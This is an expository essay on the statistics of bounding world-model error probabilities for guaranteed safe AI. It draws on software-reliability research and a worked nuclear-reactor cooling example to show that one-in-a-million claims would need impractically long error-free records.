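# How much observation can support a one-in-a-million claim about world-model error

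## What a model-error probability is and where a safety guarantee uses it

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which developers aim to prove, to a stated probability, that an AI system will avoid harm. Such a proof is about a mathematical description of the world, so its conclusion holds in the physical world only as far as the description is right. The guarantee therefore depends on the probability that the description is wrong, which the proof does not supply. For a system that could do great damage, this probability has to be very small, perhaps one in a million, and someone has to justify it. Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants faced much the same difficulty with software decades ago.

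*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, sets out three components of a safety guarantee. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's environment responds to its actions. The safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier proves, or bounds, how well the system meets the specification relative to the world model, so the guarantee depends on that model being accurate. The forum post *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* gives the example of a car, where one could formally verify that it will not crash in some situation if Newtonian physics is correct, but nobody is going to formally verify the physics.

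Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on six levels. Level 0 has no explicit world model. At level 1, the model is a trained black-box simulator. Level 2 uses a machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models (models of which quantities influence which, and how strongly), and developers test whether the generator gives reasonable credence to models written by human scientists. At level 3, human experts have audited the causal model in full. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physical law, meaning that it permits everything the detailed physics permits. Level 5 uses no particular model and instead requires a specification that covers all possible worlds. Levels 1 to 4 each have a definite model, so there is a chance that it is wrong. Robotics researchers use "world model" more loosely, mostly for learned predictors. The University of York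 (2026) says the capabilities of these models are becoming foundational in robotics and autonomous driving, but that safety-critical use brings further requirements, including operational boundaries and assurance evidence.

Every model is inexact, so "wrong" needs a narrower meaning. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), a paper on how to read very small risk estimates, calls a model adequate if it predicts the relevant features of a system at the required precision. Newtonian mechanics is adequate for many purposes, but not for electron orbitals. Similarly, a model error is an event that the model rules out or makes far too improbable, in a way that matters to the specification. An adequate model has no such errors anywhere in its stated domain of use. The symbol $\varepsilon$ denotes the claimed upper bound on the probability of a model error per step.

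Suppose a controller runs the cooling circuit of a power reactor by setting pump speeds and valve positions. Once a minute, its world model uses the current temperatures, pressures and flows, together with the controller's next setting, to predict the range in which each reading should lie a minute later. The specification is that the fuel never gets hotter than a fixed limit. The verifier proves that the controller meets this specification as long as the readings stay within the predicted ranges. A model error is a minute in which the readings fall far enough outside those ranges to matter, for example because a valve sticks in a way the model does not include. The model makes 525,600 predictions a year, any of which could be wrong.

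### From one step to a year of steps

Dalrymple and colleagues deal with the passage from one step to many in a footnote. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ on each step, and the verifier has proved that a policy (the rule by which the system picks its actions) is safe for $n$ steps in the model. Then the policy is safe in the world for $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. The reasoning is short. On a run without a model error the world has done only what the model allows, and the proof covers everything the model allows. Harm therefore needs at least one error, and the probability of having none is a product:

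$$P(\text{no error in } n \text{ steps}) = P(\text{none at step 1}) \times P(\text{none at step 2} \mid \text{none before}) \times \dots \times P(\text{none at step } n \mid \text{none before})$$

If every factor is at least $1-\varepsilon$, the product is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, the reactor's chance of at least one model error in a year could be as high as 41%.

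The product fails without the conditions "none before". If corrosion is certain to push the plant outside its model exactly once, at a minute drawn evenly from the first million minutes of operation, then at the start each minute has an error probability of one in a million. But the chance of an error within the first year is 525,600 in a million, or 52.6%, which is higher than the product allows. This happens because the hazard grows with each minute that passes without an error. A plant that reaches the end of the year without one has a chance of about 2.1 in a million of an error in the next minute. Real equipment wears out in roughly this way, though less regularly.

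When $\varepsilon$ bounds only the unconditional probability of an error at each step, the union bound still applies. The chance of at least one error is no more than the sum of the chances at each step, so the policy is safe with probability at least $1-n\varepsilon$. The corrosion case meets that bound exactly. The union bound and the product $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ differ negligibly while $n\varepsilon$ is small (at $n\varepsilon = 0.01$ they give error chances of 1% and 0.995%), but the gap widens as $n\varepsilon$ approaches 1. After a million steps, a little under two years for the reactor, the union bound guarantees nothing, while the product still gives a 37% chance of no errors.

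Errors can also cluster. A single mistaken pipe diameter might make the model wrong in every minute, while without that mistake the model is never wrong. If the chance of the mistake is one in a million, the chance of error is one in a million for any given minute and also for the whole year. An unconditional per-minute probability of one in a million is therefore compatible with a yearly chance of error anywhere from 0.0001% to 52.6%.

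With the conditional bound in place, the arithmetic for the reactor runs as follows.

| $\varepsilon$ per one-minute step | Largest chance of an error in a day | In a year | In 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.14% | 41% | practically certain |
| $10^{-9}$ | 0.00014% | 0.053% | 2.1% |
| $1.9\times10^{-12}$ | 0.00000027% | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0.004% |

A yearly figure of one in a million therefore needs an $\varepsilon$ of about $1.9\times10^{-12}$ per step, or about $1.1\times10^{-10}$ per hour. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini, and separately Butler and Finelli, found that software testing becomes infeasible for rates below roughly $10^{-7}$ per hour, which is nearly a thousand times higher than the rate needed here.

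A similar theorem from probabilistic verification defines "wrong by $\varepsilon$ per step" more exactly. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, compare two Markov chains, which are systems whose next state depends by fixed probabilities on the present one. They call two states $\varepsilon$-close if they look the same to an observer and if, whenever one moves into a set of states with probability $p$, the other moves into a matching set with probability at least $p-\varepsilon$. The matching states must also be $\varepsilon$-close. Informally, one can run the two chains side by side so that they diverge with probability at most $\varepsilon$ on each step. Bian and Abate prove that, over $k$ steps from $\varepsilon$-close states, the probabilities of any observable sequence of events differ by at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$, which is no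 more than $k\varepsilon$. This bound cannot be improved in general, because some pairs of chains attain it, such as a pair in which one chain never reaches a bad state while the other enters it with probability $\varepsilon$ at every step.

They also show how a plausible definition of closeness can fail. Several earlier papers required only that two related states have nearly equal probabilities of moving into any whole group of related states. This weaker definition treats a long row of states as one group if each is nearly identical to its neighbour, even when the two ends behave in opposite ways. So for any $\varepsilon$ above zero, two starting states can count as close even though one is certain to reach a target within two steps and the other is certain not to. A modeller who compared the cooling model with the plant only on coarse categories ("normal", "warm") could therefore get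 a tiny $\varepsilon$ that supports no guarantee.

*A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) contains a bound in which error accumulates only until the run ends, so $\varepsilon$ is multiplied by at most the expected number of steps before then. For a robot that finishes or abandons its task after ten steps on average, the multiplier is at most ten, even if the formal horizon is a thousand. The cooling controller runs all year, so its multiplier is still the full number of steps.

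In these theorems, one can calculate $\varepsilon$ because both systems are specified mathematically. Bian and Abate calculate it for a toy weather model. They divide its continuous humidity scale into 1,000 cells, compute a 36.54% chance of two consecutive rainy days within three days, and guarantee that this figure is within 0.3 percentage points of the exact answer, which is 36.58%. For the reactor, the second system is the plant itself, and nobody has written down its transition probabilities. In their footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues take $\varepsilon$ as given without explaining how to obtain it.

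### The proof term and the model term

So far the proof has been perfect, in the sense that harm could not happen without a model error. Verifiers of probabilistic models often deliver less than that, a small bound on the probability of harm. The general case follows from the law of total probability:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{harm} \mid \text{no model error})\,P(\text{no model error}) + P(\text{harm} \mid \text{model error})\,P(\text{model error})$$

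Two of the factors are hard to know, but no probability exceeds one, so replacing both by one can only raise the right-hand side:

$$P(\text{harm}) \le P(\text{harm} \mid \text{no model error}) + P(\text{model error})$$

The verifier affects only the first term, the proof term. If the reactor's $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-9}$ per step, the model term is about 5.3 in ten thousand per year. With a proof term of one in ten thousand, the bound on yearly harm is about 6.3 in ten thousand. Making the proof term a hundred times smaller lowers the bound to about 5.3 in ten thousand. Tightening the proof further would barely change the bound, because the model term makes up nearly all of it.

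Ord and colleagues used the same equation for expert reports on catastrophic risks. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, one chance in a thousand of catastrophe. The reader's overall probability should then be just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. The one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw was, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite a study of the medical literature that found a raw retraction rate of 6.3 in 100,000 papers and estimated that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are also never retracted. Retraction rates in medicine are only a rough guide to the reliability of a reactor model, but it would be surprising if they were too high by the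 factor of a thousand or more that a one-in-a-million claim needs.

"Probing the Improbable" calculates the chance that an argument is sound by multiplying the chance that its theory is adequate, the chance that its model is adequate given the theory, and the chance that its calculations are correct. A formal proof mainly guards against calculation errors. This is useful because such errors are not negligible. The paper reviews hospital dosing errors, which occur at rates of 1 to 2%, and suggests that one mistake in a thousand simple calculations is not unreasonable for risk analysts. But a proof does not make the theory or the model more likely to be adequate.

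When a proof puts a risk at something like one in a billion, practically any alternative to its model raises the estimate, because the true risk can be only slightly lower but could be much higher. For ordinary risks, Ord and colleagues grant that the true risk could as easily be lower than the proof's figure as higher.

The inequality can be too pessimistic because it treats every model error as harmful. Many surprises in a cooling circuit would not affect the fuel, and the operators would catch some of the others. In the report's example, the chance of harm given a flaw was only one in a thousand. But the proof covers only what the model allows, so it cannot be evidence for any such discount. The plant's owner would have to justify the discount separately, for example with evidence about containment or an independent shutdown system.

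The model term can also be split into smaller terms. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) bounds a system's residual risk by an empirical estimate plus separate error terms, including one for inaccuracy in the modelled environment and one for statistical estimation. The environment term is the difference between the real and modelled frequencies of scenarios, weighted by each scenario's risk. This split is useful for identifying sources of error, but calculating the environment term exactly would require the real frequencies, which are uncertain.

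### A rate of errors, or a credence that the model is inadequate

"The model is wrong with probability one in a million" can be read in two ways. It can describe a rate, meaning that in each minute of operation the plant has a one-in-a-million chance of doing something outside the model. Or it can describe a credence, or degree of belief, that the model is inadequate at all, in which case there is a 999,999-in-a-million probability that it will never make an error in its domain, however long the plant runs. For the reactor, the first reading allows a 41% chance of an error in a year, while the second allows a one-in-a-million chance whether the reactor runs for one year or forty.

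Software engineers know this distinction well. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, describe two camps, a statistical one that estimates the probability of failure per execution and a "perfectionist" one that seeks confidence that a program has no dangerous faults at all. They connect the two through the probability of surviving $T$ executions without a failure:

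$$P_{\text{surv}}(T) = P_{\text{perf}} + (1-P_{\text{perf}})\,P(\text{no failure in } T \mid \text{faulty})$$

Here $P_{\text{perf}}$ is the probability that the program is perfect. The probability of survival is at least $P_{\text{perf}}$, however large $T$ is. If the program instead has a fixed failure rate above zero, its probability of survival falls towards zero as $T$ grows. How much this matters depends on exposure. In their example, a nuclear protection system faces two demands a year for 30 years, and with a failure probability of one in a thousand per demand it still has a 94% chance of handling all 60 without failure. An airliner type makes 3.6 million flights, and with a failure probability of one in ten million per flight it has only a 70% chance of completing them all without failure. The cooling controller would take nearly 16 million steps in 30 years, so a very small failure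 rate matters for it too.

In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) compare two ways to be 90% sure that a system will survive 10,000 independent demands. An assessor must either show that the failure probability is no more than about one in 100,000 per demand or be 90% confident that the system has no faults. Another advantage of the second approach, they point out, is that freedom from faults does not depend on the operating distribution (how often each situation arises in use), as long as the range of situations stays the same. A failure rate does depend on it, so the rate can change when the system moves to a new site.

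A model's adequacy can be given a probability even though the model either is adequate or is not. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, define such a probability for software. They treat the program as a random draw from all the programs that the same development process could have produced for the same problem. The probability of imperfection is the share of those programs that are imperfect. The assessor is also uncertain about the size of that share, and more evidence can reduce this uncertainty. For the cooling model, the probability would be the share of models, built by such a team with such methods, that go wrong somewhere in their domain.

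Both kinds of claim came up in the assessment of Sizewell B, the British nuclear plant where Littlewood and Rushby's work has its origins. The plant has two protection systems, either of which can shut the reactor down. The primary system contains about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that this software was correct, and the requirement was a failure probability no worse than one in a thousand per demand. The secondary system is hard-wired and far simpler, and a high credence that it had no design faults might have been defensible.

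A credence that a model is adequate doesn't measure how likely failure is if the model is inadequate. Strigini and Povyakalo imagine flight software that is 90% likely to be free of catastrophic faults but otherwise fails on one flight in a hundred, and they doubt that anyone would accept it. Bertolino and Strigini note that the first Ariane 5 rocket carried a guidance defect that was certain to destroy the mission. An assessor therefore wants to multiply the credence that the model is inadequate by the chance that an inadequate model would err. If the credence that the cooling model is inadequate is one in a thousand, and an inadequate model would err with probability one in a million per minute, the chance of an error in a year is about 0.04%.

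The credence reading seems to suit systems that run for a long time, since the figure does not decay with use, but in practice it supports only modest claims. Bertolino and Strigini suggest that a claim of perfection could be plausible at something like 90% confidence, and only for very simple programs that people have checked with great effort, or for narrow kinds of failure that a formal proof excludes. They would base such figures on the record of similar products from the same process, but they note that nobody was collecting those statistics. Supporting a one-in-a-million chance of model error this way would take a record of something like a million comparable models, almost none of them inadequate.

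## How much error-free observation a small bound requires

Without a record of a million comparable models, engineers can still try to measure the error rate of the one they have. At the reactor, they run the world model alongside the plant, compare each minute's readings with the predicted ranges, and count the minutes in which the readings fall far enough outside to matter. The best possible count is zero. Even then, the upper bound they can put on the error rate depends on how many minutes they have watched and how confident they want to be.

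### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the model errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in each minute, whatever happened in earlier minutes. It then gets through $n$ minutes without an error with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, and a model with a higher error rate gets through less often. If $n$ is so large that $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ is no more than some small number $\alpha$, a model worse than $\varepsilon$ had at most a chance $\alpha$ of producing a clean record. The engineers can then claim the bound $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\alpha$. Confidence in this classical sense is one minus the chance that a system worse than the claimed bound would have passed the same test. Solving for $n$ gives

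$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{-\ln(1-\varepsilon)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\varepsilon}$$

The logarithm is 3.00 for 95% confidence and 4.61 for 99%, so a bound of one in a million requires about 3.0 million error-free minutes at 95% confidence and 4.6 million at 99%. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% lengthens the required record by only about half, but making $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller makes the record ten times longer.

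For one reactor making one prediction a minute, the required records are as follows.

| Claimed $\varepsilon$ per minute | Largest chance of an error in a year | Error-free time for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | practically certain | 21 days | 32 days |
| $10^{-6}$ | 41% | 5.7 years | 8.8 years |
| $10^{-9}$ | 0.053% | 5,700 years | 8,800 years |
| $1.9\times10^{-12}$ | one in a million | 3.0 million years | 4.6 million years |

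After 5.7 years without an error, the engineers can say with 95% confidence only that the chance of an error in the coming year is no more than 41%. To get that bound down to one in a million, they would need 3 million error-free years. The length of a step doesn't change this figure, because they can treat each year as a single trial and would then need 3.0 million trials without an error. More plants shorten the time only in proportion to their number, so a thousand identical reactors, all running the same model, would need 3,000 years.

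Drug researchers use the same arithmetic when nobody in a trial suffers a particular side effect. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the exact upper limit on the rate, $1-\alpha^{1/n}$. Their example is cisplatin, a cancer drug that causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients at a certain dose. If seven patients also receive a protective therapy and none of them loses hearing, a researcher can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate with the therapy is below 31%. Seven patients are enough only because 31% is such a high limit. For larger trials, the 95% limit is close to $3/n$. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, presents this as the "rule of 3" that regulators require when a trial has found no case of a side effect.

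A record that contains an error can still support a bound, but the bound is higher. The engineers now need the probability that a bad model would produce at most one error. With $x = n\varepsilon$, that probability is close to $e^{-x}(1+x)$, which falls to 5% at $x = 4.74$, so the 95% bound is about $4.74/n$. For two errors, the probability is close to $e^{-x}(1+x+x^2/2)$ and the bound is about $6.30/n$. To support a one-in-a-million claim, the reactor's engineers would need a record of 9.0 years with one error, or 12.0 years with two.

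These figures assume that the engineers chose the length of the test beforehand. Suppose they plan to stop after 3.0 million minutes if there are no errors, and otherwise to continue to 4.74 million and pass the model if it has made only one error. A model with an error rate of exactly one in a million would pass at the first stage with probability 5% and at the second with probability 2.6%. The confidence is therefore 92.4%, although each stage alone would give 95%.

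### A million safe miles

Dalrymple and colleagues overlook the factor of three in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They write that if an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles safely without its test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably less than one in a million miles in the same operating domain. But a car that fails on average exactly once per million miles completes such a test with probability

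$$(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-1} \approx 37\%$$

The confidence is therefore 63%. A car whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would pass this test more than one time in three, so passing is a weak basis for letting a car on the road, though it may be enough to justify the word "probably". At 95% confidence, a million clean miles support a bound of three failures per million miles, or one in about 334,000 miles. Supporting a bound of one per million takes 3.0 million clean miles at 95% confidence and 4.6 million at 99%.

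The example is a small part of Dalrymple and colleagues' argument. They offer it as the simplest kind of quantitative assessment and point out that it could stop holding if other drivers became more aggressive around autonomous cars. They argue for proofs relative to a world model because tests alone depend on such assumptions. However, the $\varepsilon$ in their footnote is also an error rate, so a developer who wants to establish it by observation has to watch the model for as long as a tester would have to watch a car to get the same bound.

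### Why a better test does not shorten the record

Counting errors seems like a crude use of the data. The cooling circuit has many instruments, and a good statistician might hope to learn more from a year of readings than that every reading stayed in range.

A comparison of two hypothetical plants shows why this does not help. At the regular plant, the world model is adequate and never errs. The erratic plant behaves the same way, except that each minute there is a chance $\varepsilon$ of something the model rules out. If all other chance events turn out the same at both plants, every instrument gives the same readings at both until the model's first error at the erratic plant. After $n$ minutes, the two complete records are identical with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, that probability is 59% after a year.

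Any procedure that judges the model by its record must treat identical records alike, whether it is a statistical test, a neural network or a panel of experts. If it always accepts the model at the regular plant, it accepts the model at the erratic plant with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Reducing this lower bound to 5% takes 3.0 million minutes, the same as for simple counting. If the procedure rejected some clean records at random, it would reject adequate models just as often.

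A year without near misses is good evidence only if errors usually follow a warning, such as readings drifting towards the edge of their range. Errors in the erratic plant come without warning, so the record cannot show whether the real plant is like it. Ruling that out takes knowledge from outside the record, such as a physical reason why temperatures cannot jump. An engineer who knew which conditions were likely to cause errors could also shorten the record by creating those conditions deliberately, which would raise the chance of an error per test. Both methods depend on the outside knowledge being correct.

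Littlewood and Strigini (1993) came to the same view of software in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They did not expect better mathematical or statistical techniques to solve the problem, because the difficulty was a lack of evidence.

### The Bayesian version

A 95% confidence level limits how often a bad model would pass the test. The plant's owner would probably rather know the chance that the next year will go without an error. Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation because it gives a single probability for the event of interest.

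They treat the failure rate $\lambda$ as unknown and start from an observer's beliefs about it. To represent an observer with no prior belief, they give equal weight to every possible value of $\lambda$. A system with failure rate $\lambda$ gets through a test of length $t_0$ without failing with probability $e^{-\lambda t_0}$. After such a test, Bayes' theorem gives the observer's beliefs about $\lambda$ the density $t_0e^{-\lambda t_0}$. The probability that the system survives for a further time $t$ is the average of $e^{-\lambda t}$ over those beliefs:

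$$R(t) = \int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, t_0\, e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t+t_0}$$

When $t$ equals $t_0$, this probability is one half. An observer without prior belief who has seen a system run for a thousand hours without failure should therefore give only even odds that it will run for another thousand. Littlewood and Strigini point out that if the median time to failure must be $10^9$ hours, the observer must see $10^9$ hours of failure-free operation, or about 114,000 years.

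For the reactor, 5.7 clean years give an 85% probability that the next year will also be clean. Reducing the chance of an error in the coming year to one in a million takes 999,999 clean years. This is about a third of the classical figure, because the Bayesian calculation averages over possible error rates instead of guarding against a high one. Littlewood and Strigini say that the two approaches generally agree to within an order of magnitude unless the observer starts with very strong beliefs. With this prior, the observer's credence that the rate is below $\varepsilon$ exactly equals the classical confidence, $1-e^{-\varepsilon t_0}$. So a million safe miles would also give this observer a credence of 63% that the car fails less than once per million miles.

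Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is "rather unrealistic". It gives equal weight to equal ranges of $\lambda$, so the range from one to two failures an hour gets a million times the weight of the range from zero to one failure per million hours. They chose it because a more common prior for representing ignorance does not yield a proper probability distribution when no failures are observed. An observer with good reasons to expect a reliable system can start from a better prior. But in their worked example, a short test convinces the observer of extreme reliability only if the observer nearly believed in it already.

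A similar calculation applies to how confident an observer can be that the model is adequate at all. Suppose a method of building models has produced $n$ adequate models in $n$ attempts, and the observer started with no view about how often it succeeds. Littlewood and Strigini give the probability of success on the next attempt as $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After 20 adequate models in 20 attempts, the next has a one in 22 chance of being inadequate.

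### How long a life test takes

Regulators commonly asked makers of civil airliners for fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. Littlewood and Strigini do not find this excessive, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have roughly a one-in-ten chance of such a failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Engineers traditionally check a failure rate with a life test, in which they run copies of a system under operating conditions and record when they fail. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long this would take for flight software with a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ over a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about $10^{10}$ hours, so the expected wait for the first failure is about 1.14 million years with one copy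 on test, 114,000 years with ten, 11,400 years with a hundred, and 114 years with 10,000. Butler and Finelli add that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

These are expected waits for a first failure, and a test that stops there is a poor one. Butler and Finelli consider a tester who wants to tell a system that meets the requirement from one that is ten times worse. If the tester stops at the first failure and accepts a 5% risk of rejecting the good system, the bad system passes more than half the time. To cut that to about 1%, the tester must wait for three failures, which would take an expected 342 years with 10,000 copies. An error-free test would also take about 342 years with 10,000 copies, because 95% confidence requires 3.0 billion ten-hour missions.

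Testing can support less ambitious claims. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calculates that it takes about 4,600 failure-free demands to show, with 99% confidence, that a protection system fails no more than once in a thousand demands. For one in ten thousand it takes 46,000, and he reports that engineers ran a test of this size on the primary protection system at Sizewell B. Systems that run continuously are harder to test. Showing a mean time to failure of 10,000 hours with the same confidence takes about 46,000 hours of failure-free testing, or a little over five years. For 100,000 hours it takes more than 50 years, unless the testers can run several copies at once.

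Safety engineers still disagree about what the 1993 results rule out. In the mailing-list thread *FOSDEM talk by Paul Sherwood*, Jones (2025) disputes another engineer's reading of Littlewood and Strigini's paper. That engineer takes the paper to show that statistical evaluation cannot establish the reliability required at levels 2 to 4 of the four "safety integrity levels" in industrial standards. This is too sweeping for protection systems that rarely have to act. Level 2 requires such a system to fail on fewer than one in a hundred demands, and about 460 demands without a failure are enough to show that at 99% confidence.

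Looking back on the paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) also deny having set a fixed limit, though readers had often credited them with a ceiling of $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$ per demand. They argued that the amount of evidence needed depends on the claim and the confidence level, and that the amount it is feasible to collect varies between systems and changes with technology. Faster computers, for instance, have made much longer simulated tests possible, though doubts about the test equipment then limit what one can claim. For the reactor model, the zero-failure bound implies that three weeks of error-free observation could support a claim of $10^{-4}$ per minute, but that a claim of one in a million per year would require far more observation than any practical test could provide.

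### Repairing the model after each error

So far, the model has stayed the same throughout the test. In practice, engineers correct the errors they find in a world model, as programmers fix bugs. Each correction should improve the model, so one might hope to reach a very low error rate through repeated corrections, without collecting 3 million error-free years of observation.

Software engineers have studied this process with reliability growth models. These statistical models use the times between successive failures to estimate how reliable a program has become as programmers fix the fault behind each failure. Littlewood and Strigini applied such a model to test data from a command and control system. The table gives some of their results, with times in seconds.

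| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. After 130 repairs, the program still failed about once every 18 minutes. These figures come from one program and one statistical model, but Littlewood and Strigini report consistently seeing the same diminishing returns in their own work. Littlewood later gave a second example, a system in actual use whose designers changed its software and hardware after several hundred failures. Its failure rate fell more and more slowly, to about one per hundred hours, and Littlewood left open whether it would eventually approach zero.

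This is because faults differ greatly in how often they cause failures. Testing tends to find the frequent ones first. The remaining faults are rarer, so each takes longer to find, and removing it improves the program less. Adams studied problem reports from large IBM systems in 1984. In each of the nine products that Littlewood tabulates from that study, about a third of the faults would each show up only about once in 5,000 years of running.

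World models could have the same pattern. Suppose the cooling model leaves out a thousand mechanisms, each of which would cause an error about once in 5,000 years. Together they cause an error about once every five years. Whenever a mechanism causes an error, the engineers add it to the model, and the error rate falls by a thousandth of its original value. After a century, they would have added about 20 of the thousand mechanisms, and the error rate would be about 2% lower.

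Butler and Finelli estimated how long debugging would take to make a program reliable enough for flight. They used data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, in which the failure probability of a program called A1 fell from 0.98 per input to 0.00077 over six stages of debugging. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these figures implies that each further repair cuts the failure probability to about a quarter of its previous value. The target is a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ per ten-hour mission, or $2.78\times10^{-15}$ per input at ten inputs a second. On the fitted line, the program reaches this target after programmers remove 23 bugs. But the 23rd bug causes a failure only about once in $10^{14}$ inputs, and finding it would take an expected 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

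This calculation favours the repair method, because it assumes that a line through six points holds for another eleven orders of magnitude and that every repair works. Testing a finished program to the same target without a failure would take about 3.4 million years at 95% confidence, so even on these assumptions repair is only about ten times quicker for A1, and about 75 times quicker for the most favourable of the other programs. Butler and Finelli also considered a system that receives one input a minute, like the reactor model, with a target of $10^{-9}$ per hour. Program A1 would then need 17 repairs, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 22 billion inputs, or about 42,000 years at one input a minute.

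Repairs can also introduce new faults, and Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair could make a program. They cite evidence that some large systems reach a stage where the next repair is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. An estimate based on earlier improvement is therefore not enough for a safety-critical system, because it contains no information about the latest repair. Littlewood's conservative solution is to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only the failure-free time since the last repair.

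Suppose the cooling model makes an error at the end of its fourth year and the engineers correct it. If they start the count again, they need another 5.7 clean years to claim one in a million per minute, for a total of 9.7. If they could be certain that the correction had made nothing worse, they could keep the old record and use the bound for a single error, which would take 9.0 years in all, only eight months less. If the error had come at the end of the first year, starting again would have been quicker, at 6.7 years in all.

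A team that restarts the test after each repair will eventually get a clean run by luck, even if the repairs achieve nothing. If every version of the model has an error rate of one in a million, each has a 5% chance of completing 3.0 million steps without an error. By the 14th version, the chance that at least one has passed is better than even. Someone who saw only the successful run would claim 95% confidence that the model's error rate is below one in a million. This is unlikely to happen with the reactor, where each full run takes years, but a controller that acts every millisecond completes 3 million steps in 50 minutes.

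The reactor's more likely problem is that no version of its model lasts long enough. If engineers revise the model once a year, no version can have an error-free record longer than a year. At 95% confidence, a year without errors supports an upper bound of 5.7 errors per million minutes. At that rate, the chance of at least one error in the following year would be 95%.

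## Why a world model is harder to test than a program

The software figures are based on the assumptions that a tester can tell whether each run failed, that the runs are independent, that each kind of input is as common in testing as in use, and that nobody is searching for inputs that make the program fail. A protection system that rarely has to act nearly meets these conditions. All of them are harder to meet for a world model, so the 5.7 error-free years needed to support a one-in-a-million claim about the reactor's model are close to a best case.

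### Judging a probabilistic prediction

A tester can compare a program's output with its specification. On each demand, the protection system either shut the reactor down or did not. The reactor's engineers could check the cooling model the same way because it predicts ranges, and a reading far outside its range is an error. Many world models give probabilities instead. If a model gives a 50% chance that the coolant gets warmer in the next minute, neither a warmer nor a cooler reading refutes it. Only a long series of outcomes can refute it, and the length needed depends on how far the true probabilities are from the predicted ones.

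The relevant measure is the squared Hellinger distance. For outcomes with predicted probabilities $p_i$ and true probabilities $q_i$, it is

$$h^2(p,q) = 1 - \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}$$

*The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) studies how many independent observations it takes to decide which of two distributions, $p$ or $q$, produced them. It starts from the known result that, if both are equally credible beforehand, the number is proportional to $\log(1/\delta)/h^2(p,q)$. Here $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of choosing wrongly, and $h^2(p,q)$ is the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 if the two distributions agree and 1 if they have no possible outcome in common.

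If the model assigns zero probability to an event that the plant produces with probability $\varepsilon$, then $h^2$ is about $\varepsilon/2$ and the number of observations needed grows as $1/\varepsilon$, in line with the zero-failure bound. If the model instead assigns a 50% chance to a warmer reading and the true chance is 50% plus $\varepsilon$, then $h^2$ is about $\varepsilon^2/2$ and the number needed grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. When $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the first case requires roughly $10^6$ observations and the second roughly $10^{12}$. The table gives more exact figures for a tester who accepts a 5% chance of passing a wrong model and at most a 5% chance of failing a right one.

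| Probability in the model | Probability in the plant | Observations needed | Time at one a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 3.0 million | 5.7 years |
| 0.000001 | 0.000002 | 16 million | 30 years |
| 0.001 | 0.001001 | 11 billion | 21,000 years |
| 0.5 | 0.500001 | 2.7 trillion | 5.1 million years |

A careful modeller would give a stuck valve a small probability instead of ruling it out. The second row shows that this makes the model harder to check, because a single stuck valve is no longer evidence against it.

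A difference as hard to detect as the one in the last row also has little effect. If the model's only fault is that the true chance of a warmer reading is 50.0001%, then over a year the probability of any pattern of warmer and cooler readings differs between model and plant by at most 0.06 percentage points. The general bound $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$ would allow a difference of 41 points. The $\varepsilon$ in Bian and Abate's theorem covers both kinds of difference, so nobody could establish it by observation for a model that gives probabilities. Engineers lose little by counting only the events that the model excludes or makes far too improbable, as long as the other differences are spread over common outcomes.

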